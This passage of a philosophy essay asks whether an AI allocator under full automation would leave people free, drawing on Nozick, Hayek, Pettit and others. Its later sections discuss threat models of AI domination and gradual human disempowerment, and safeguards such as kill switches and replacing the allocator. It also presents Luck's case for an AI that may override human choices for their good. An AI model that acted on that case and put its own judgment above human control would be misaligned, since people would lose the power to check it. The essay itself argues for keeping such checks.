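Cohen (1986) recalls that reading Nozick's book disturbed his "then dogmatic" socialist convictions. In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, Cohen (1995) sets out to refute Nozick's main argument against socialism.

He denies that people who stay at home keep what they had, because what people can do with their share depends on how much others have. Suppose everyone had $5,000 under D1, and Maria never went to a game. If a corner site came up for sale, nobody could outbid her by much. After the season, Chamberlain can offer about fifty times as much as she can. People born later will also have to live with his wealth, though they never bought a ticket. The fans might regret giving one man so much power, but each knows that withholding a single quarter would make no difference.

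Nozick asks in a footnote whether a transfer might change a third party's options, so *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) isn't quite right when it complains that he ignores the harm a voluntary trade can do to others. He responds by asking what we would say if the two parties had used their money in the same way without trading. A thousand fans could also crowd Maria out of the property market. This shows that losing an auction is not always an injustice, but it doesn't answer Cohen's worry about one person gaining lasting power over others.

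However, Cohen's reply justifies less interference than a strict egalitarian might want. It gives us a reason to stop people with large fortunes from buying up land, newspapers and politicians, and taxes and ordinary laws could do that. But a rich basketball player who spends his money on cars threatens nobody's freedom, so the reply gives us no reason to stop him, or to stop Maria from accepting a bottle of wine.

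In "Libertarianism Without Foundations", his 1975 review of the book, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that Nozick "starts from the unargued premise that individuals have certain inviolable rights" (quoted by the libertarian Mark Friedman in *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of*). The Chamberlain example depends on such a premise, because it assumes that D1 gave the fans an absolute right to their money. An egalitarian who designed D1 would instead have let people spend their money as they liked, on the understanding that anyone who received a large income would pay tax on it. The fans could transfer only the rights they had, so Chamberlain has no grounds to object to the tax.

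Mark Friedman replies that if people's mental autonomy protects even hateful speech from a majority, it should also protect their decisions about their resources. But property restricts other people in a way that opinions don't, since others may not enter an owner's field. A right that restricts everyone else needs more justification than Nozick gives it. In a foreword to a later edition of Nozick's book, Nagel praised its account of how rights limit what we may do to people, but still denied that these rights include an unlimited right to property.

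### Guaranteeing a floor

Nozick concedes that "some very weak patterns" might survive free exchange. The dividend in regime B, the market with a large unconditional payment, is a good candidate. Everybody must receive a certain sum every month, but nobody has to have it left at the end of the month, so Maria can spend hers in a day or give it to her sister without breaking the rule.

Somebody still has to pay for guaranteed provision. Imagine a hundred people whose machines and land bring in a total of 10,000 a month. The government takes 40 percent and pays each person 40. Someone who owns nothing lives on 40. Someone whose property brings in 100 pays 40 and gets it back, while someone whose property brings in 500 pays 200, receives 40 and ends up with 340. At the same rate, Chamberlain would pay $100,000 on the $250,000 he collects in quarters, and no official would have to monitor the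 games or find out who bought tickets.

Nozick foresaw this reply, and wrote that maintaining a pattern may require interfering only "periodically". A tax is interference, since people who refuse to pay will eventually face force. But much of his argument's appeal comes from the image of officials breaking up one friendly exchange after another, which a yearly tax at a known rate doesn't do.

The objection fits regime C better, because there an allocator decides who may use each kitchen and factory. Even so, the allocator need not police every trade. If it provides everyone's food and housing every month, a diner who trades away his wine is still guaranteed both. It could let people swap personal belongings and forbid only private ownership of land, power stations and large machines. Full automation would make that rule hard to enforce, because a household robot that can build another robot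 is both a personal belonging and a factory. The allocator would have to inspect people's homes, limit what their robots could do, or accept a private economy growing alongside its own.

### Is taxation forced labour?

Nozick's objection to taxes on wages is more serious than his complaint about interference. He writes that "taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor". If Maria works 40 hours a week and pays a quarter of her wages in tax, she works 10 hours for purposes that other people have chosen. Nozick says this makes them part-owners of her. In a footnote he admits he is unsure whether such taxation is forced labour or only very like it.

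Taxpayers can choose their jobs, or earn less and pay less, but Nozick answers that a system of forced labour could also let people choose among several tasks. He then compares a man who spends his free time watching sunsets with one who works overtime to buy cinema tickets. Most of us would not force the first man to give up an evening to help the needy. Nozick asks why we may take part of the second man's overtime pay for the same purpose.

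This is a good question for anyone who wants to tax wages while leaving leisure alone. However, a dividend large enough to live on would let any taxpayer stop working, which forced labourers cannot do. So the comparison with forced labour is weaker in regime B than in most countries today, where many people must work and then pay tax on their earnings.

If machines do all the work, taxing the income they produce takes no hours of labour from anyone. Nozick wrote that a fuller discussion would extend his argument to interest and profits, but he did not give one. He could say that an owner once worked for the money that bought her robots, though this would not cover grandchildren who inherit them. Or he could argue only from her ownership of the robots, without appealing to labour. The dispute would then be about how anyone comes to own the machines, or the land and energy the machines use.

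### Who owns the land under the machines?

John Locke held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick doubts that mixing labour is enough. He asks whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste his juice. He therefore relies on Locke's further condition, the proviso, that there be "enough and as good left in common for others".

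Nozick's version of the proviso is milder than Locke's words suggest. Taking an unowned thing is wrong if it leaves others worse off than they were when they could use it freely. They can't complain merely because nothing is left for them to claim. An owner whose taking would otherwise violate the proviso can keep the thing by compensating those it makes worse off. The proviso also limits what owners may do later. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, though Nozick suggests he could if his own precautions had saved it.

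He thought a free market would hardly ever violate this condition. He argued that private property makes an economy so productive that people without land live far better than they would if nobody owned any.

This reasoning depends on people without property having something to sell. Cohen examined the proviso by imagining two people who live off common land. Suppose each gets 10 from it. One then fences it all off, hires the other for 11 and keeps 20. The hired man has gained 1, so the proviso is satisfied. Cohen thought this was too lenient, because the hired man could have had much more than 11 if he had fenced the land first or if the two had owned it together.

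If the owner now has a robot, he no longer needs to hire anyone, so the other man gets nothing, 10 less than he had before the fence went up. On Nozick's own theory, the owner must make up the loss or take down the fence.

So full automation would turn the proviso into an argument for guaranteed provision, even in regime A, the market without a guaranteed income. Nozick considered an early version of Widerquist's argument, Charles Fourier's claim that everyone was owed a minimum income as compensation for losing access to the land. He answered that compensation was owed only to people for whom civilisation was a net loss. In regime A that might be most people, but the compensation could be very small, because their loss is measured against life on land that nobody owns.

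Left-libertarians would pay people more. They agree with Nozick that each person owns herself and her talents, but think the natural world belongs to everyone in some equal way. Thomas Paine had a similar idea in *Agrarian Justice* (1797), which proposed that landowners fund a payment of £15 to everyone at age 21 and £10 a year to everyone over 50. Hillel Steiner thinks each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Michael Otsuka would give larger shares to people who can do less with them, such as disabled people, so that everyone has the same chance of a good life. Some libertarians reply that natural resources matter little compared with what people make of them. Cohen disputes this claim in *Once more into the breach of self-ownership* (1998).

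Nozick cites a suggestion by the economist David Friedman that unimproved land and raw materials produced at most 5 percent of American national income. If the average income is 100, an equal share of that 5 percent is 5, which would not free anyone from a bad boss. But if automation made the economy ten times larger and the percentage stayed the same, the share would be 50, or half of today's average income. The percentage might also rise, since good land would be one of the few things machines could not produce.

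Left-libertarianism therefore offers a way to pay for regime B without taxing work. It gives little support to regime C, because people who own the value of land equally can receive their shares in cash.

### Rules and commands

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Friedrich Hayek objected to planning on grounds that do not depend on who owns what. He distinguished general rules, which a government announces in advance and applies to everybody, from orders to particular people. A highway code is a set of general rules, because it leaves drivers to decide where to go. Hayek thought planners could not avoid giving orders to particular people, because no general rule settles how many pigs farmers should raise or how many buses a city should run. Somebody has to weigh one group's needs against another's each time, and people cannot plan their lives around decisions that nobody has made yet.

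An AI allocator could follow rules more strictly than any official. For example, it could announce that it would assign restaurant kitchens by lottery, which would answer Hayek as far as Maria's application is concerned. It would still have to decide how many kitchens and telescopes to build. It might settle everything by applying one enormous formula without favouritism, but if nobody could predict the result, the formula would help Maria plan no more than an official's whim would. Market prices can also wreck her plans, since her rent may double without warning. Hayek would say that nobody had ordered her out, but that might not reassure her much.

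Regime B fits Hayek's ideal fairly well, because one tax rate and one dividend apply to everyone and people know both in advance. Hayek also accepted a minimum income, and in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he defended "a sort of floor below which nobody need fall" for people unable to provide for themselves. He had in mind people who could not earn enough in the market, and under full automation that would describe almost everyone without property.

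The economist Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). In his example, a person may earn $600 before paying tax, and the government pays half of any shortfall. Someone with no income receives $300. Someone who earns $200 is $400 short, so she receives $200 and has $400 altogether. Recipients would spend the money as they chose, and Friedman hoped the scheme would replace most other welfare programmes. So a person can believe in free markets as firmly as Hayek or Friedman did and still accept a floor, though Nozick's theory would allow a compulsory one only as compensation.

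A July 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Human Progress, draws on Hayek to argue against AI planning. It argues that an AI can learn only from the past, while prices come from people bidding for things now and guessing what others will want. The point about the past is weak, because human entrepreneurs have no data from the future either. But the article also cites Hayek's view that freedom is valuable because it makes room for "unforeseen and unpredictable actions". Nobody knows whether a town wants Maria's cooking until she opens her doors. In regime C she would have to persuade the allocator to let her try, whereas one advantage of private property, Nozick notes, is that a person with a new idea doesn't have to persuade any single person or small group.

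### A business as part of a life

John Tomasi's *Free Market Fairness* (2012) treats economic liberty as valuable in itself, while most arguments for it treat it as a means to things such as wealth or protection from the state. Rawls counted the right to own personal belongings and to choose an occupation among the basic liberties, but not the right to own a business or a factory. Tomasi thinks this leaves out something that many ordinary people care about. His example is Amy, who drops out of college, takes a low-level job grooming pets and eventually opens her own grooming shop. By saving, taking a risk and running the shop in her own way, she becomes partly the author of her life. Tomasi would protect her right to do this about as strongly as her right to speak or worship. He also accepts a tax-funded safety net.

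In regime C, Maria would still have much of what she wanted, including the cooking and the company of her guests. But she could not charge them and use the money to open a second restaurant without asking permission. She would also never find out whether people liked her food enough to give up something else for it.

The right to start a business deserves protection even though most people never use it and can direct their lives perfectly well as nurses or poets. Most people never publish a pamphlet or join a minority religion either, and we protect their right to do so. Amy's need for savings or a loan is more awkward for defenders of markets. If owning a business can matter this much to a person's life, it matters that people without money cannot do it. Tomasi's argument therefore supports a dividend large enough to save from, and counts heavily against regime A as well as regime C.

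### What could an allocator add?

In regime B Maria can quit her job, live on her dividend, save part of it, rent premises and charge for dinner. If regime C offers her the same options without the right to trade, she has less freedom there.

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that we should keep markets and democracy however capable AI becomes. They rely partly on the first welfare theorem, which holds that a competitive market without defects such as monopoly or pollution is Pareto-efficient. A second theorem holds that, under suitable conditions, such a market can reach any efficient distribution if a government first redistributes wealth appropriately. They conclude that even a superintelligent planner devoted to everyone's welfare could not, in principle, improve on the outcome of a market with the right transfers.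 At best it might reach the same outcome at lower cost, but they expect AI to make bargaining, checking quality and detecting fraud much cheaper in markets too, so the saving would probably be small.

The argument also implies that an ideal market could not beat an ideal planner. It assumes lump-sum transfers, meaning taxes and payments that do not depend on anything a person can change. Real governments mostly tax income and profits, which discourages some useful activity. To set the right lump sums, a government would need to know a great deal about each person's circumstances, much as an allocator would. The theorems also concern how well people's preferences are satisfied, not how free people are. But if the two systems satisfy preferences equally well, there is a stronger case that the market makes people free, because it also lets them trade.

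Goldstein and Salib also doubt that abundance would make prices pointless. However rich people become, they may still prefer some things to others, and when two people want the same thing, one of them has to lose. Socialists can accept this and still ask who loses. Suppose Maria can spare 900 a month from her dividend for the corner site, and a woman who owns fifty factories can spare 5,000 to use it as a private art gallery. Maria would lose every auction for the site, but she would have a 5 percent chance of getting it if an allocator drew lots among twenty applicants.

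Some other things are hard to buy even when everyone has a similar amount of money. An insurer may refuse a person who is already ill, and no individual can buy clean air for herself alone. An allocator could supply such things as a right.

But a government can deal with these problems without taking over the rest of the economy. It can pay for everyone's health care, tax pollution and set aside some corner sites for a lottery. It can also tax the value of land, so that much of what the gallery owner pays goes into everybody's dividend, including Maria's. Each measure gives regime B a feature of regime C while leaving most trade free.

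Private power is harder to deal with. If a few people own the machines, they may use their wealth to influence elections, or threaten to move their investments abroad unless the government cuts the dividend. Goldstein and Salib answer that early fortunes do not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie once had huge advantages in oil and steel, yet neither of their companies dominates its market today. Even if one private company owned all the AI labour, they argue, a democratic majority could easily expropriate it or regulate it heavily. They also think a state that lived on taxes from AI would still need its citizens, because the AI's owners could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production.

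That threat would protect ordinary people only if many of them were owners. If twelve families owned the machines, only those families could go on strike, and everyone else would depend on them. Rockefeller also needed thousands of workers, whereas the owner of automated factories with automated guards would need hardly anybody. Goldstein and Salib recognise that much depends on who owns AI, and argue that redistribution would spread ownership more widely. That seems right, but it gives voters a reason to start redistributing before a few owners become too powerful to tax.

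A socialist who prefers regime C for this reason must explain how voters too weak to tax the owners could take away their property and set up an allocator. Voters strong enough to do that could have voted for a large dividend instead. The best answer is that taking over the machines once may be easier than defending a tax every year against people who remain rich. Swedish voters, after all, did not prevent the deep cuts to their unemployment insurance.

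This is a good argument for public ownership of the machines, but public ownership does not require an allocator. Under regime B, a citizens' fund could own most of the robots and pay everybody an equal share of the profits, while Maria rented her premises and charged what she liked for dinner. Replacing the fund with an allocator would prevent some people from growing rich enough to outbid or outlobby the rest. But whoever set the allocator's aims would control the homes, tools and premises as well as the machines, and no independent owners would be left to oppose them.

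## Are people free if a kind allocator could withdraw what it provides?

Suppose the allocator gave Maria her kitchen and ten tables twenty years ago and has never since turned down a reasonable request or punished a complaint. It could still take everything back tomorrow, and nobody could stop it. By Berlin's negative standard she has lost no freedom, but Philip Pettit's theory implies that she has been unfree for all twenty years.

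### The kindly master

Pettit takes his idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where the opposite of a free person was a slave. A slave with a kind master might come and go as he pleased and never be beaten, but only because his master allowed it, so the Romans still counted him as unfree.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit set three conditions for one agent to dominate another:

1. The agent is able to interfere with the other person.
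2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the person could otherwise make.

Interfering can mean removing an option, replacing it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If the allocator announced that its critics would lose their kitchens, Maria could still criticise it, but she would lose her restaurant. The allocator would have replaced her option of criticising it and keeping the restaurant with a worse one.

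An allocator that controlled every farm and kitchen would prevent Maria from feeding herself, so if it stopped providing food, she would have no other way to eat. Someone might object that withdrawing a benefit isn't interference, since a neighbour who has brought her soup every Sunday can stop without making her less free. But the neighbour, unlike the allocator, doesn't keep her from getting food elsewhere.

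The second condition matters most for a benevolent allocator. In 1997 Pettit called power arbitrary if its holder could use it at pleasure, without regard to the interests or opinions of the people it affected. To avoid this, he required that something *force* the holder to follow people's interests as they themselves see them. The allocator considers Maria's interests all the time, but nothing forces it to, so its power is still arbitrary by his definition. In his 2026 paper he explains "arbitrary" as meaning roughly "unchecked", so a power can be arbitrary even if its holder has only ever made wise and fair decisions.

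Pettit is most concerned with unchecked power over the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society. His examples include communicating, associating with others, moving house and getting access to material resources. People have enough protection if they pass what he calls the eyeball test, which means they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

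One of his examples is an employer who could fire someone for her politics but lets her say what she likes. Anderson makes a similar complaint about American employers, and it applies more strongly to a sole provider. Maria's boss controls only her wage, in a town with other restaurants, and he needs a cook. An allocator in regime C would control her home, food and medicine as well as her kitchen. She would have nowhere else to apply, and it would not depend on her for anything. Even welfare states, where people can sue the government and vote it out, have used benefit sanctions to direct how people live.

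### A master who means well

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster for human freedom, since a pet can roam the house only as long as its owner allows it.

Sparrow first considers the reply that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only in our interests. He answers that a benevolent dictator does the same and is still a dictator. Power that follows our interests is compatible with freedom only if we could resist it when it stopped doing so. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then carried out their decisions would be better. But he thinks a free people's government must be "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify itself to citizens and loses its power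 if it can't convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow a machine so much cleverer than everyone else.

Perhaps designers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm us. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but he still thinks we would be unfree, because the machine could harm us if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were *unable* to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine limited in this way would be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours.

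Sparrow's argument is convincing about a machine that nobody could switch off, but people would have a check on an allocator's power if they could shut it down and run the economy without it. His answer about fixed motives also leaves out the people who set those motives. If a few engineers could rewrite the allocator's aims, Maria would live at their mercy, even if the allocator could not change those aims itself.

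### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God, whom many philosophers think of as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. People could not overthrow God or look him in the eye as an equal, and he could interfere in any choice they made. So if a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, God would too, and anyone who wants to be free should hope God does not exist. People who would like God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

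Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a friendly AI that helps people create technologies whose luxuries slowly corrupt them, until they decide to attack any civilisation in the galaxy that might threaten their comfort. An AI that could not act against human interests would fail to stop them. Luck thinks one that could stop them would be better, even though it would dominate them. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while something can still interfere when it is right to do so. He compares this with childhood. Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because removing all of it would sacrifice the care and intimacy children need.

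Luck does not deny that the AI would dominate people. He argues that the loss of freedom might be worth it, which doesn't support the claim that an allocator would make people freer. His example is also about stopping people from slaughtering others, and an AI could have the power to prevent a war without the power to take away anyone's food. The allocator would keep its power over Maria for life, whereas parents normally lose theirs when a child grows up. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

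### Power or rank?

Niko Kolodny, who criticised Anderson's account of employers, attacked the domination theory itself in a 2023 book. In passages that Pettit quotes, he accuses republicans of worrying about other possible worlds instead of "what happens right here, in the actual world". He also thinks their standard would make everyone unfree. Maria's neighbours could get together and drive her out of town. If that possibility is enough for domination, they already dominate her, and so does every other group strong enough to harm her. Organising citizens to control the government wouldn't help, because the citizens could turn on one of their own.

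Pettit answers that an allocator that can evict Maria has that power now, whereas a mob that might form does not yet exist. She should worry about how likely she is to suffer harm in both cases, but only the allocator actually has power over her. A group can also dominate someone without being formally organised. For example, racist customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would support him in telling her to leave.

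He compares citizens who control their government to drivers, who together prevent collisions by following the rules of the road. Drivers have no shared plan for attacking cyclists, so their power to prevent collisions does not give them the power to attack. Similarly, voters have a procedure for removing a government but none for persecuting Maria.

Pettit's answer works for ordinary elections, but less well for an allocator that people could instruct directly. If a town's residents could vote every evening on any question they liked, they could easily vote to take away Maria's kitchen. To use Pettit's answer, a society would have to let people vote on the general rules for assigning kitchens but not on who should lose one.

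Kolodny cares more about rank, as he did in his reply to Anderson. In his view, only individual human beings can outrank one another, so Maria could be inferior to the people who set the allocator's aims but not to the allocator itself. He also thinks unequal power matters less when people can easily escape it or when it covers only part of their lives, but neither would be true of a sole provider.

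Rank also depends on attitudes, and Pettit uses Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* to show why this is a weakness. Suppose the husband, Torvald, regretted his legal power over his wife, Nora, and treated her with complete goodwill. Under Kolodny's theory, Nora would then have no complaint about her rank, even if the law stayed the same. Pettit's theory is the better guide for Maria here, because a software update could change the allocator's attitude overnight.

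### How citizens could check a provider

Pettit thinks people need a powerful state, because only law can protect them from one another. He would limit what the state can do to them. A right to emigrate stops it from keeping people in. General laws and independent courts stop it from singling anyone out. Elections, lawsuits and protests limit its discretion over the content of those laws.

None of this ensures that each person gets her way. If the authorities build a prison behind someone's house, she should be able to regard it as tough luck, meaning that the proper procedure would have put it there even if nobody in power disliked her. Maria could regard losing a lottery for the corner site as tough luck if everyone knew the rules in advance, as Hayek wanted, but not if the allocator could leave her out of the draw without giving a court its reasons.

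The right to leave is harder to secure, since she would need another country to take her in and provide for her. Pettit offers a sketch to show that citizens could in principle control a state without becoming a new master themselves. He doesn't try to show that anyone could build such a system.

### When governments no longer need people

Courts and elections protect people only while those in power respect them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and shoppers steer these institutions deliberately, but states have also needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight. That gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

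Full automation could put every government in that position. If machines produced the income, governments would no longer depend on workers for tax revenue. Automated forces might carry out orders that soldiers can refuse, such as firing on a crowd. If AI systems wrote and interpreted the laws, the laws might be too complicated for people to use in their own defence. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because each government or company might replace people with machines only to keep up with its rivals.

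Redistribution could even add to the danger. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when people live on state support instead of paying taxes, they lose influence over the state, while the state gains economic leverage over them. A guarantee that workers won while they could strike might not survive once nobody needed their work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, but an advocate of regime C already assumes full automation.

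The economists Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, think this view may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many old and disabled people whose labour has little market value, and no law of nature requires them to stop. But the workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while the owner of a robot factory has fewer such reasons to pay for Maria's dinner.

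Norway gives better grounds for hope. It was a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The parallel is imperfect because its government needs Norwegian workers, but Norway's example suggests that people should secure guarantees before they lose their bargaining power.

### What could stop a withdrawal?

Trammell and Ho order the main proposals for sharing income after full automation by how much control each would give people over capital, the machines and other assets that produce the income. The first five rows of the table follow their order, from least control to most. The last three rows are safeguards a society could add.

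| Arrangement | What would stop a withdrawal | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the owners of machines | Pressure from other owners to keep giving | The owners, if they agreed to stop |
| Basic income | Tax law and voters | A legislature, or owners too powerful to tax |
| Public wealth fund | The state's ownership of shares | The government that runs the fund |
| Shares that each citizen owns | Property law | A government that seized the shares or stopped enforcing the law |
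| Citizens' own machines with "kill switches" | The owners' ability to stop production | Anyone who could seize or disable the switches |
| Constitutional right to provision | Courts and a difficult amendment procedure | Whoever controls the police or the machines that enforce rulings |
| Several providers | The ability to switch | The providers, acting together, or a supplier they all depend on |
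| Power to contest and replace the allocator | Courts, elections and a working substitute | The allocator, if nobody could manage without it |

A public fund can keep collecting dividends from a company that moves abroad, but politicians can divert the money. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's oil dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the dividend, like other spending, needed approval in each year's budget.

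Shares that people own individually would be harder to take, since a government would have to seize them from millions of owners. But people can lose shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold their vouchers cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would also stop Maria from selling her shares to pay for a restaurant.

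Owning shares also depends on other people's cooperation. *Keeping capital is the challenge* points out that a stake is worth little if its owner can't prove it is hers or check that she receives everything it earns. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people who live off machines to the landed aristocracy, which owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution and lost its dominance afterwards.

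Kill switches would give citizens the kind of leverage that strikes give them now. Each citizen would own particular machines and could shut them down if the government or the companies stopped respecting her rights. Trammell and Ho present this as an extreme illustration and acknowledge the immense risks. If one of the machines powered a hospital, the patients' lives would depend on the will of whoever held its switch.

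A constitutional right gives people grounds to go to court. In 2000 South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled that the government's housing programme was inadequate because it neglected people in desperate need. But Irene Grootboom, who had brought the case, was still living in a shack when she died in 2008. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on an OpenAI blog, opens by quoting James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" could hold back people determined to gain power. That doubt would be more serious if the allocator also controlled the machines that enforced the court's orders.

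Having several providers helps most when they decide independently. If three independent providers each have a 2 percent chance of cutting Maria off in a given year, the chance that all three do so is 1 in 125,000. If all three run the same AI model, that chance could be close to 2 percent.

To be able to replace the allocator, people need another way to run the farms and power stations. Without one, a vote to switch it off would endanger everyone's food. A society that took its power to replace the allocator seriously would keep a second system ready and regularly practise using it, even though this would waste some resources.

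Regime B could combine all these safeguards. Regime C could offer constitutional rights and a way to replace the allocator, but it rules out private ownership of the machines. It could have several providers only by splitting the allocator into parts that people could choose between.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over whether people should give AI this much power. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps based on human values. Such an economy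 is close to regime C, and it would give Maria a strong reason to please the allocator.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Elon Musk has predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", the status Sparrow objects to.

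Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

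Despite their quarrel, the two sides have stated similar positions. Castro reports that Altman called gradually handing society's future over to AI a "terrible idea", and Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*, reports that Amodei used the same words about letting AI govern.

Some people in the industry expect a handover to AI whether or not they want one. Dean Ball of OpenAI said in a lecture that insiders agree on it "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", but he urged his audience to reject that view (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no alternative. If people who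 build AI believe a handover is inevitable, they have less reason to work on ways of taking power back.

Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern from letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. A program that sends everyone the same dividend each month is completing a task, because voters or their representatives have already set the amount. An allocator that decides whether a corner site becomes Maria's restaurant or someone else's gallery is governing, even if its designers describe each decision as a task.
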